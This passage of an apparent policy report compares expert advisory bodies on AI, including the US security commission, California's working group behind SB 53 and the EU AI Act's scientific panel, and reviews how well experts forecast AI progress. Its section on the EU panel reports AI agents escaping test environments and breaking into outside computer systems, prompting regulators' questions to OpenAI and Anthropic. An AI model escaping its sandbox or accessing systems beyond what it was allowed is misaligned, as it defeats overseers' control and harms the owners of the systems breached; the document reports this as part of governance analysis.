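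Senior members of six congressional committees chose 12 of the 15 commissioners, the defence secretary chose two and the commerce secretary one. Many of the legislators who would receive the advice had therefore helped choose who wrote it. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission. Other members came from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google, all of which sold cloud computing or hoped to sell more of it to the government.

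The commission's most useful asset was probably its full-time staff, who turned many of the recommendations into draft legislative language. Without such a draft, a congressional aide who likes an idea has to decide which agency should carry it out and how it fits existing law. Congress also passes a defence authorisation act every year, so a proposal that misses one can be considered for the next. The commission issued recommendations in batches during 2020 instead of saving them for its final report, so legislators had some to use in that year's bill.

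Yll Bajraktari, the executive director, said the staff would spend six months after the final report helping the White House, Congress and the Pentagon carry out its main recommendations, according to Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*. They wanted specific proposals in the next defence act.

The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* cites Tara Rigler, a former spokesperson for the commission, as saying that lawmakers had put 19 of its recommendations into the defence act for 2021. These included testing recruits' aptitude for computational thinking, training personnel departments to find AI talent, and funding AI research outside defence. The act became law on 1 January 2021, two months before the final report, so all 19 must have come from the earlier batches.

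The count comes from the commission's side, but readers can check individual items against the act. For example, Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021* describes a steering committee of senior defence officials. The commission had proposed a committee on emerging technology in 2020 and wanted a senior intelligence official to help lead it. The act lists only Pentagon officials as members, and the committee was to expire in October 2024. It would still be a success in a count of enacted recommendations, although Congress changed its membership and made it short-lived.

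The count also doesn't show what Congress would have done without the commission. Senators had introduced a bill to fund AI research in May 2019, before the commission published any recommendations. Rigler credited the commission with prompting the State Department to form a cyberspace bureau, but the department had told Congress in 2019 that it planned to create one. The commission more plausibly influenced the narrower items, such as the recruits' test, which few legislators would have thought of on their own.

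### Secrecy and the chair's investments

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence held no open meetings in its first year, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which sued for access in 2019. That December, McFadden (2019), in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, refused to dismiss EPIC's claims under the Freedom of Information Act, which requires agencies to hand over existing documents on request. The same judge then considered whether the commission also had to follow the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which has rules on open meetings, and decided in *EPIC v. AI Commission* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2020) that one body could be subject to both laws. Bloomberg Law's *AI Panel Led by Former Google Head Must Meet in Open* (2020) reports that it mattered that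 the commissioners were not federal employees.

The commission then opened its meetings and released thousands of pages to EPIC, and the two sides settled in July 2021. The public could see how the commission prepared its final report. But the commission had sent Congress its first recommendations before the June 2020 ruling, so some of the advice that reached the 2021 act was developed in private.

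Opening the meetings did not reveal what Schmidt owned. In 2022 CNBC reported that he and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he chaired the commission, without disclosing them publicly. CNBC found no indication that he had broken any ethics rule. The commission wanted the government to spend much more on AI, which could raise the value of such companies, so readers of its advice had good reason to want to know about his investments. The investments do not show that the advice was wrong, and many people without any also wanted more spending. Publishing the chair's holdings would have been little trouble for the commission and would have made its spending recommendations easier to defend.

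### California's working group

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have barred developers from releasing a very large model if it posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, partly because it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. He also announced that he would ask experts to help design better rules.

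Governor of California (2025) names the group's three leaders as Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 and had recently co-founded an AI start-up. Her stake in the industry was a reason for caution, but it also meant that the bill's opponents would find it hard to dismiss her if she supported new duties for developers.

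The group published a draft in March 2025 and took public comments before issuing its final version on 17 June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) looked at how other industries had handled dangerous products. Tobacco and oil companies had known about some of the harm they caused long before the public did, which strengthened the case for making AI developers disclose what they know. The final version also noted that evidence of risks from biological weapons and loss of control had grown since the March draft.

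National Law Review's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* (2025) describes the California report's approach as "trust but verify". Bommasani and colleagues wanted developers to publish more and report harmful incidents, and the state to adjust the rules' thresholds as the technology changed. They also recommended protecting whistleblowers and independent researchers who test models, but did not endorse any bill.

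### What ended up in SB 53

Wiener had introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January 2025. By the end of February it covered whistleblowers and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster, so neither idea could have come from the group's March draft. In July, three weeks after the final report, he added duties on transparency and incidents and said he was following the group's recommendations. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, a year after the veto.

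| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Bommasani and colleagues (June 2025) | SB 53 (signed September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Combine computing power with other measures, and revise them | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Safety plans | Write, follow and publish a protocol, with redactions | Disclose safety and security practices | Large developers must publish a framework and follow it |
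| Incidents | Report within 72 hours | Require developers to report; let users report too | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Whistleblowers | Protect employees and contractors | Protect them, and consider including contractors | Protect employees who work on the most serious risks |
| Outside checks | Annual audits from 2026 | Protect independent researchers who test models | No audits and no protection for researchers, but developers must describe their use of outside evaluators |
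| Dangerous models | No release at unreasonable risk; ability to shut models down | No such recommendation | No such duty |
| Public computing | Plan for CalCompute | No such recommendation | Plan for CalCompute |

Most of what SB 53 has in common with the report was already in SB 1047. Wiener had wanted published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection before the group existed. The vetoed bill also provided for revising thresholds, by having a state agency update them every year. Legislators mostly left out the report's advice where it went furthest beyond Wiener's earlier proposals, such as on protecting independent researchers.

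The report is also a poor explanation for the provisions that were dropped. SB 53 does not ban the release of a dangerous model, but the 2024 veto gave Wiener an obvious reason to drop that ban whatever the experts wrote. The July version of the bill still required audits starting in 2030, and legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

The report probably mattered most for timing. Wiener could present the July additions as the advice of the governor's own experts, one of whom had opposed his previous bill, and Newsom could sign a law on frontier models without seeming to reverse himself. When he signed SB 53, his office said that it built on the group's recommendations. He accepted the same threshold of 10^26 operations as in the previous bill, which he had vetoed partly because it regulated models by size. But the duties in SB 53 were much lighter, so he might have signed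 it without the report. Wiener probably would not have added so much to the bill in July if the group had advised against new duties.

### The EU's scientific panel

Unlike the two American groups, the EU's panel has a continuing role in enforcing an existing law. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to set up a panel of independent experts. They advise national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

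The Commission invited applications in June 2025 and appointed 60 experts on 1 June 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), they serve renewable two-year terms. Each EU country, and each close partner such as Norway, must have between one and three experts on the panel. At least 80 percent of the experts must come from these countries. The members' list on the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page shows that 50 of the 60 do. The other ten include two Americans and a Chinese researcher.

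Members may not have conflicts of interest involving companies that provide AI systems or models, or take instructions from anyone. The Commission publishes their declarations of interest alongside their biographies, as critics have asked the UN panel to do. Most members work in universities, but the rules do not exclude people with past ties to developers. Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, for example, used to work at OpenAI, and Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested OpenAI's models. Excluding everyone with such experience would have left few members who know how developers test a model, so publishing the declarations seems a better safeguard. Yoshua Bengio is also a member, which adds to the overlapping roles that Kahl has criticised.

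The Commission chose the experts and decides what to do with their advice. Members can nominate their chair, and they picked Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, but unlike JASON's leaders, they cannot choose new colleagues. If the Commission found the panel troublesome, it could decline to renew some of its members in 2028.

### How a qualified alert works

The panel's strongest formal power is the "qualified alert". Members can issue one if they have reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or if they think it meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations meets these conditions, and the Commission can classify smaller models the same way if their abilities or reach are comparable.

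If the experts lack evidence for an alert, a third of them (20 in a full panel) can authorise one member, the rapporteur, to ask the Commission to demand documents from the developer. They have to show that the request is necessary and proportionate, and the AI Office may refuse it. The experts can still issue an alert after a refusal, but they would have to base it on evidence from other sources.

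The panel then votes on the alert by simple majority, so a few worried experts cannot send one on their own. The alert must identify a contact at the company, set out the relevant facts and give the experts' reasons.

After an alert, the Commission can demand information from the developer and test the model, if necessary with outside experts, who may come from the panel. It can ask the developer to reduce the risk and, in a serious case, to restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. If the model was not already classed as a systemic risk, the Commission can designate it as one, and the developer must then assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. Fines can reach 3 percent of the developer's annual sales.

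The Commission does not have to do any of this, and it can use most of these powers without an alert. An alert is therefore most useful when officials have missed a danger or would rather not look into it. In the second case, a reasoned warning from a majority of the experts would at least make inaction harder to explain.

The Commission had announced no qualified alert by early December 2026, and its accounts of the panel's work, including one from 25 November, do not mention any. This suggests that the panel has issued none, but an alert could contain confidential information that delays its publication.

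Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on alerts for a year from August 2025, when the rules for general-purpose models began to apply but most of its own enforcement powers did not. But it did not appoint the panel until June 2026, so nobody could issue an alert for the first ten months of that year.

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The panel first had practical influence through an informal route. On 9 October, the Commission called a special meeting after AI agents escaped from tests and broke into outside computer systems. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told the experts about incidents involving OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and organisations that evaluate models. The AI Office then took the panel's advice when requesting information about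 security, outside testing and how companies monitor the use of their models.

A second round followed on 6 November, when officials sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents. They asked about every case in which a model had broken out of its test environment, whether it had affected anyone in the EU, and what each company had changed since. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirms that the panel contributed questions to the requests.

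These are good questions, and the experts did not need a majority vote to suggest them. More worryingly, ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) records Virkkunen saying that companies had been reporting incidents, as the Act requires, yet the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She also said companies did not always know what their own agents were doing. If so, the panel may be unable to learn of a danger in time to warn about it, even with the Commission's full cooperation.

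The incidents have also raised a legal problem, because some lawyers think the AI Act covers only models already on the market. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the case as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. A Commission official told reporters that the rules would not apply to testing itself, but would apply if a model got out and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The companies may contest this in court. California's law is clearer, since it requires large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

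On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. If the proceedings begin, the panel will have helped to gather evidence for them without using its main power. At its November meeting, the panel was still settling the scope of its first projects on cyberattacks, manipulation, weapons and loss of control.

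The three groups differed in how easily officials could ignore their advice. Members of Congress could reject the American commission's draft text by leaving it out of a bill, though having the text already drafted made it much less work to accept. Newsom would have found it awkward to veto a second bill that followed his own experts' advice, but that advantage lasted only until he made his decision, and it depended on Wiener having a bill ready. The EU panel can use its legal trigger for as long as the relevant parts of the AI Act stay in force. This could prove the most durable of the three routes, but nobody yet knows how the Commission would respond to an alert it did not want.

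## What made these groups effective and how they failed

A legal trigger like the EU panel's alert can put advice in front of officials who did not ask for it, but some influential groups never had one. The President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) could only advise Eisenhower, and in 1958 he followed its advice on the space agency and nuclear tests. The groups also differed widely in size, secrecy and funding.

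| | JASON | 1946 consultants | PSAC | Ozone technology panel (TEAP) | SAGE | UN panel on AI | US security commission on AI (NSCAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 30 to 40 at summer studies in 2011 | 5 | 16 | About 20, plus committees of about 20 each | No fixed membership; over 350 people during Covid-19 | 40 | 15 |
| Who picks members | Its own leaders | Acheson's committee | The president | Governments | Chief scientific adviser and officials | UN General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Mostly senior members of congressional committees |
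| Who picks questions | Sponsors, in talks with JASON's leaders | Acheson's committee | White House and members | Mostly governments | Mostly Cabinet Office officials | Governments set the field; members choose subjects for briefs | Congress, in broad terms |
| Secret or company data | Military secrets | Atomic secrets, without limit | Government secrets | Some company knowledge, through members | Government data, often days old | No right to company data | Government secrets |
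| Source of money | Agencies, study by study | US government | White House | Largely members' employers and governments | Government; most experts unpaid | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund | Congress |
| Channel | Report to the sponsor | Acheson's committee, then the Secretary of State | Science adviser who saw the president | Annual meeting of governments | Chief scientific adviser briefs ministers | General Assembly and Global Dialogue | Draft legislation for Congress |
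| Openness | Half to three-quarters of studies classified | Secret work, published report | Mostly confidential | Public reports | Secret at first; papers public from March 2020 | Public reports, unpublished declarations of interest | Closed meetings until a 2020 court ruling |
| Clearest result | 1995 finding that helped Clinton sign the test ban | Basis of the American plan at the UN | Civilian space agency | Faster end to CFCs | More distancing from 16 March 2020 | September 2026 brief, which Guterres backed | 19 recommendations in the 2021 defence act |
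| Clearest failure | 2017 forecast about deep learning | No Soviet agreement | Nixon closed it | Governments funded little more than half its lowest estimate in 2026 | Wrong doubling time in March 2020 | No known change of policy so far | Chair's AI investments undisclosed |

Historians and journalists mostly study groups that became famous. A committee whose report nobody read leaves little record, but it may have had the same features as the successful ones. Nobody knows what governments would have done without the advice. Eisenhower might have set up a civilian space agency anyway. With seven groups and at least five plausible causes of influence, a comparison cannot isolate any one cause. The most useful evidence comes from groups that succeeded without a supposed cause, because they show that it was not necessary.

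### Questions and clients

JASON did well when officials asked questions that physics could answer, such as whether a hafnium bomb would work or whether old warheads were still reliable. The engineers who tested water-washed circuit boards for the ozone treaty had a similarly well-defined task. JASON did much worse in 2016, when the Pentagon asked it broadly about AI and machines with general intelligence.

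A narrow question can still get a wrong answer. SAGE's modellers overestimated the epidemic's doubling time, a single number, for much of March 2020. A group can also have influence without a narrow question. PSAC helped settle who should run the American space programme, which no calculation could decide. In 1946 Acheson's committee was supposed to consider only safeguards, and the consultants' plan existed only because the committee went further. NSCAI had a very broad mandate, but its most plausible influence was on narrow items such as the recruits' aptitude test. Narrow recommendations may therefore matter more than narrow questions, since an official can adopt a narrow recommendation without accepting a whole theory.

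Almost every success involved a client who wanted the group's advice. Clinton wanted to sign the test ban, and Newsom needed an AI bill he could sign after vetoing an earlier one. The client also has to be able to act. McNamara accepted JASON's finding that the bombing of North Vietnam was failing, but he could not persuade Johnson. Guterres supports the UN panel's conclusions but can only urge governments to follow them. In early 2020, ministers consulted SAGE constantly but did not tell the scientists what they hoped to achieve. This suggests that wanting advice is of limited use if the client has not decided what the advice is for.

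The supersonic airliner is the best counterexample. Nixon did not want to hear that the project was a poor investment, so Garwin made his case to Congress, which ended the funding. Advice may also have been least needed in the cases where it looks most powerful, because a president who already wanted to sign a treaty might have signed it without the experts.

### Independence and long service

JASON's members have other jobs, so they could refuse the three members DARPA wanted to add. Most of PSAC's members also had secure university posts, but those posts could not save the committee, which had only one client. Secure outside jobs make it easier for members to give unwelcome advice, but a group probably needs more than one client to survive the reaction to it.

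Officials often follow advice from people with limited independence. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence included executives of companies that sold cloud computing, and Congress still enacted many of its proposals. The engineers who advised on the ozone treaty were useful partly because they worked for the companies that had to change. Independence therefore matters mainly for making advice sound and helping people outside the government trust it, rather than for getting officials to follow it.

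Long service helps when the same question recurs. JASON's members have reviewed the nuclear weapons laboratories for decades and can remember which ideas have failed, and the ozone panels could revise their own earlier estimates. But the 1946 consultants mastered a new subject in weeks, and California's working group finished within nine months of the governor's veto. Long service also helped JASON little with AI in 2017, a subject far from the physics in which about half its members had trained. When members stay for decades, fewer places open for people who know the new subject.

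### Laws and budgets that make officials listen

Some governments have arranged in advance to receive advice. The Montreal Protocol requires its parties to convene expert panels before each review, and Congress sometimes withholds money from a weapons programme until JASON has examined it. A weaker requirement can also work. *AI in Criminal Justice* (Astrachan, Kharel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The agencies don't have to follow its recommendations, but they must respond to them, which makes an awkward finding harder to ignore.

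Astrachan and her fellow students at Stanford compared four kinds of American institution that might guide the use of AI in policing and the courts. They rated each on how easily it could start, how fast it could respond, and its expertise, openness, stability and influence. None did well on everything. They thought sentencing commissions, which write guidelines for judges, came closest because they combine members from different professions with a permanent research staff. These ratings are judgments, but NSCAI's record is consistent with the point about staff, since its employees turned recommendations into text that Congress could enact.

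PSAC is the clearest case of a group that had influence without any legal role, but its influence lasted only while a president wanted to listen. The ozone treaty obliges governments to hear TEAP, yet in 2026 they gave the fund far less than TEAP had estimated. The EU panel has a strong formal power that it has apparently never used. Being established by law does not guarantee survival either. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on new technology and closed it in 1995. In the short run, having an official who wants advice seems to be worth more than having a legal role, but officials leave office, and a legal role gives the group some claim to their successors' attention.

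### Small groups and shared errors

The number of pairs of members who might need to understand each other's reasoning grows much faster than the group. A group of five has 10 pairs, a group of 12 has 66, and a group of 40 has 780. The five consultants of 1946 could spend days questioning the same witnesses and then argue until they all understood the plan. A panel of 40 has to divide the work, so most members see a chapter only after someone else has drafted it. JASON avoids part of this problem by giving a study to a few members, such as the four who wrote about nuclear weapons in Vietnam.

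The usual argument for a bigger group is that individual mistakes cancel out. How far they do depends on whether the experts make the same mistakes. Suppose n equally good experts estimate some quantity. Each expert's error has variance s² (the average squared error, if the estimates are right on average), and any two experts' errors have correlation r. The variance of their average adds up n individual variances and n(n − 1) shared terms of size rs², all divided by n². This simplifies to:

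s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

If experts' errors are uncorrelated (r = 0), averaging 40 experts' estimates reduces the variance to a fortieth of one expert's. With r = 0.3, the average of five experts has 0.44 of one expert's variance, 12 have 0.36 and 40 have 0.32, and no number of experts can bring it below 0.30. Adding similar experts therefore soon makes little difference, but finding experts whose errors are less correlated can help a great deal. Five experts with r = 0.1 reach 0.28, which is lower than any number can reach with r = 0.3.

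Nobody has measured these correlations for the seven groups, but their likely sources are easy to see. SAGE's modelling teams relied on some of the same old data. JASON and the AI panel it cited in 2017 drew on the same field. A bias that everyone shares is worse still, because if every estimate is ten days late, the average is too. Large groups have other advantages. The UN panel needs members from many regions if governments are to accept its work, and five people could not cover its seven fields.

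### Groupthink and its remedies

The calculation treats experts as if each had made an estimate alone, but experts who meet also influence each other. In the early 1970s, the psychologist Irving Janis argued that this can lead capable people to a bad decision. In what he called groupthink, members want agreement so much that they keep their doubts to themselves and stop looking at alternatives. One of his examples was President Kennedy's decision to authorise the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. An article in The Psychologist points out that Janis worked from case studies, not experiments. This is a weakness, because anyone who starts with a known fiasco can probably find some signs of conformity in it.

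*Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviewed eleven laboratory studies of groupthink. Janis had thought that a close-knit group was the most important condition for groupthink, but the experiments gave this little support. In several of them, members of close-knit groups held back less. The leader's behaviour had a more consistent effect. Groups with directive leaders usually mentioned fewer facts and considered fewer solutions. In one experiment, groups tended to adopt a solution that such a leader had announced early, although their members privately agreed with it less.

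Esser also describes an analysis of ten historical decisions that gave similar results. Groupthink was associated with faulty structures and procedures, but not with close ties between members. The evidence is still thin. Nearly every laboratory study used a different task, and *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (Rose, 2011) found that researchers had adequately tested only a few of the theory's 24 variables.

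The finding about leaders at least suggests an easy precaution, which is for the chair to speak last. This matters most where the chair has a lot of control, as Bengio does over the *International AI Safety Report*. Voting rules also seem to matter. In another experiment, groups that had to decide unanimously did worse than groups that could decide by majority. TEAP's duty to report minority views reduces this danger.

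Accountability also had a useful effect. When researchers held members responsible for the group's decision, they found it harder to agree, shared influence more evenly and took fewer risks. A second study found similar effects among men but not women. Other experimenters found that groups of people with dominant personalities, who presumably find disagreement less stressful, argued more, took longer and made better decisions. JASON's members resent colleagues who miss the arguments in La Jolla, and they may be right that arguing in person is valuable.

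In structured elicitation, each expert first writes down an estimate and the reasons for it in private. This protects dissent because a junior member commits to a number before hearing what the chair thinks. The experts then see one another's answers, often without names, and may revise their own. A coordinator combines the results, for example by taking the median.

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested the value of combining estimates. In 2022 it collected forecasts about threats to humanity from 169 people, some of them subject experts and others "superforecasters", who have excellent records in forecasting contests. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the median forecasts were more accurate than individual ones by about one standard deviation,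 a large gain for very little work. The tournament included no ordinary committee, so it does not show whether private estimates are more accurate than a good discussion.

### Experts' record in forecasting AI

In the same tournament, both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, and taking the median could not remove this error. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this a probability of 8.6 percent and the superforecasters 2.3 percent. Across that question and three tests of language models, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 percent, and the superforecasters 9.7 percent. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture, so general pessimism about technology does not explain the error.

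Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend, and even the median forecasts did not clearly beat it. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no relation between people's short-run accuracy and their estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100. Governments therefore cannot yet use experts' recent forecasting accuracy to settle disputes about long-run danger.

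Experience seems to help some forecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes contests that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023. AI researchers and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress at first. By the second year the researchers had improved, but the superforecasters still underestimated it.

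The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14 percent on a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. A model from OpenAI scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A commenter on the post fairly notes that the new model had solved five of the 15 problems, and that earlier models had between them already solved three.

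The panel's next forecast went wrong even sooner. In spring 2026 the panellists forecast how long a software task the best model could complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median was 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a model from Anthropic. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, this was already within the range of both groups' median forecasts, with more than seven months of the year left.

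In the same survey, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If they do, the median expert expected that agreement in 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039. Under the survey's demanding definition, the system must outperform highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a limited cost. The experts had to predict the panellists' future opinions as well as what machines will be able to do. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute had earlier reworded a result after critics objected to how it had presented a question of this type.

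A median also hides much disagreement. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that differences between experts account for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. A minister could therefore get very different answers from two experts. A small panel could easily lean one way by chance, and its readers should see the individual forecasts along with the median.

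Some forecasters have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for 2025 were about right on several benchmarks, though 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Many of these forecasters were early in their careers and followed AI closely enough to hear about the survey from a specialist newsletter. At least one small group overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI systems surpassing humans within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of the scenario's writers, estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace they had predicted. They later raised this estimate to about 75 percent.

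*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts, including Todd's own as a member of LEAP, with 18 months of results. Todd found that superforecasters underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. But he also writes that what the leaders expected in six months typically took six to 18, which is up to three times as long and not a small error. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on employment or national income by now. A panel that raises its forecasts of models' test scores to correct for past underestimates could therefore easily overestimate their economic effects.

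Most of these errors were in the same direction, so a larger panel of similar people would have made them too. An advisory group could compare its forecasts with a simple extension of the trend and explain any difference. It could also score its members' forecasts on short-term questions, as Steinhardt did. Including company staff would probably improve forecasts of what models will do, but they also have commercial reasons to predict fast progress, so it would help to score their forecasts separately.

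AI systems may soon make such forecasts much cheaper. One system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a general forecasting contest, in September 2026, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. A panel could get estimates from several systems within minutes, though systems trained on much the same text may share many errors. Officials usually want to know what will happen if they adopt a particular policy. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The Institute is preparing a new test.

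## Expert bodies proposed for advanced AI

Early proposals for an expert body on advanced AI took the IPCC as their model. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) outlined a panel that would assess the evidence on AI safety for policymakers and the public. Its seven signatories included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the National Security Commission on AI. Later designs resemble the IPCC less, and by July 2026 the head of Google DeepMind wanted a body that could keep a model off the American market.

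### A commission and a council of states

Ho and colleagues proposed an intergovernmental Commission on Frontier AI, also in 2023. Its main decision-making bodies would draw members from many regions, while scientists would dominate its working groups. These groups would assess subjects such as how regulation affects innovation and the dangerous uses of advanced systems. Because there was little research on these risks, they would also hold conferences, publish research agendas and write a common conceptual framework, as the biodiversity panel had done.

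Ho and colleagues warned that if states nominated the experts, there would be no established discipline comparable to climate science to shield them from political interests. Broad membership could also make agreement harder. They concluded that the commission might fail to build a consensus, and that less formal panels might better suit a fast-moving field.

A more detailed design came from Oxford in April 2025, while governments were negotiating the UN panel. The governments' draft had an advisory committee of 40 individuals and an expert committee of 20. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested giving the 40 advisory seats to a council of states, which the General Assembly would elect for three years. The council would approve a committee of 15 to 20 experts from a list the Secretary-General drew up after an open call. The committee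 would then appoint four working groups of 15 to 20 people each, on capabilities and risks, AI's impacts, access to AI, and the UN's development goals. That makes 75 to 100 experts, about twice as many as on the panel governments eventually created, which has no council of states.

The committee would write an annual report that included every credible position. Any state on the council could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the text would require a two-thirds majority, and so would approving the report if the council could not reach consensus. So 27 of the 40 states could overrule the experts, and 14 could block the whole report. This is faster than the IPCC's procedure, but Morse and colleagues do not give their experts the right to refuse unsupported wording, which IPCC authors have. The drafts that working groups would publish every six months are a better protection, because readers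 could see what the experts had written before the council changed it.

### Two reports instead of one

Pouget and colleagues doubted that one body could be fast, independent and acceptable to most governments, so they proposed two reports. The UN would run a slow process covering many subjects, with governments closely involved in drafting its report. Independent academics would write an annual report on the risks of advanced AI, and governments would do little more than endorse its questions.

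The second report needed a permanent host, and they considered none of the three candidates ideal. They rated the network of national AI safety institutes as weak on global inclusiveness, partly because it was unclear whether China would join. The OECD was strong on competence, but they thought China was unlikely to take part as an equal. The International Science Council, which brings together scientific bodies from many countries, was the most independent and inclusive, but its funding was less secure.

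One proposal is for a trusted intermediary, such as a public testing institute, to collect test results and usage figures from developers, then combine and anonymise them for the panel's scientists. Developers would probably share more on those terms, but the panel might learn that a model had failed a test without learning which one.

The UN then set up a quick annual report by scientists serving as individuals, roughly what Pouget and colleagues had advised against. They had feared that such a report would dilute the discussion of risk and lack the political support that comes from drafting with governments. The fear of dilution looks exaggerated, since the panel's September 2026 brief was entirely about losing control of AI. The concern about political support looks better founded, because no government has had to agree to what the panel has written.

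### Fourteen scholars and no models

Wallsten (2026) argues in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* that reports like these come too early, because the field lacks the concepts to organise them. The term "AI safety", for example, has at least four meanings. He cites the RAND Corporation as a precedent for developing such concepts. In the 1950s, American strategists there worked out ideas such as second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a surprise attack.

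He proposes a freestanding institute with ten senior scholars, four postdoctoral researchers, and 20 to 30 visitors a year, each staying three to six months. Trustees would hire a director, who would recruit the scholars and let them choose their own projects. The institute would be well away from Washington and Brussels. Its annual budget of $11.62 million would include $4.8 million for research, $2.45 million for leadership and administration, and $1.57 million for editors and meetings, with the rest covering premises, travel, benefits and a reserve.

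Wallsten's scholars would have no access to proprietary models. He argues that RAND's strategists did not need enriched uranium to develop deterrence theory, and that a body that needs access comes to depend on the companies' goodwill. This argument is persuasive for one of his planned outputs, a library of formal models of competition between developers. It is less persuasive for two others, reports on what went wrong after an incident and an annual judgment on whether companies' safety frameworks restrain them. The scholars would need to know what a company had done internally to write either.

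To prevent capture, Wallsten proposes a $250 million endowment, with much of the money coming from AI companies. Donors could not take their money back and would have no board seats or veto. Spending 5 percent a year would provide $12.5 million. Raising the money could be difficult. The Santa Fe Institute, a research centre whose structure Wallsten admires, hoped for $300 million and has run recurring deficits even after four decades.

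Wallsten also says that if the institute's work has not informed a single policy or company decision after five years, it has failed and the founders should redesign or close it. He concedes that AI may lack a well-defined problem like the one nuclear strategists had, in which case good scholars could spend years on questions that do not matter.

### A panel on artificial general intelligence

The Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a non-profit group of former Assembly presidents, set up a High-Level Expert Panel on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) in 2025. Fair Observer's *The UN's New AI Panel* (2026), an opinion piece, reports that the expert panel's members recommended a global observatory, an international certification system, a dedicated agency and an emergency session of the General Assembly. The writer thinks the UN's official AI panel has too broad a mandate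 and should at least start a working group on AGI under Yoshua Bengio.

The working group is the most practical of these ideas because the UN panel already chooses the subjects of its briefs. An agency only for AGI would have to decide which systems count as AGI, and researchers disagree about that. An agency that tested for particular dangerous abilities would avoid this problem.

### Where advice becomes authority

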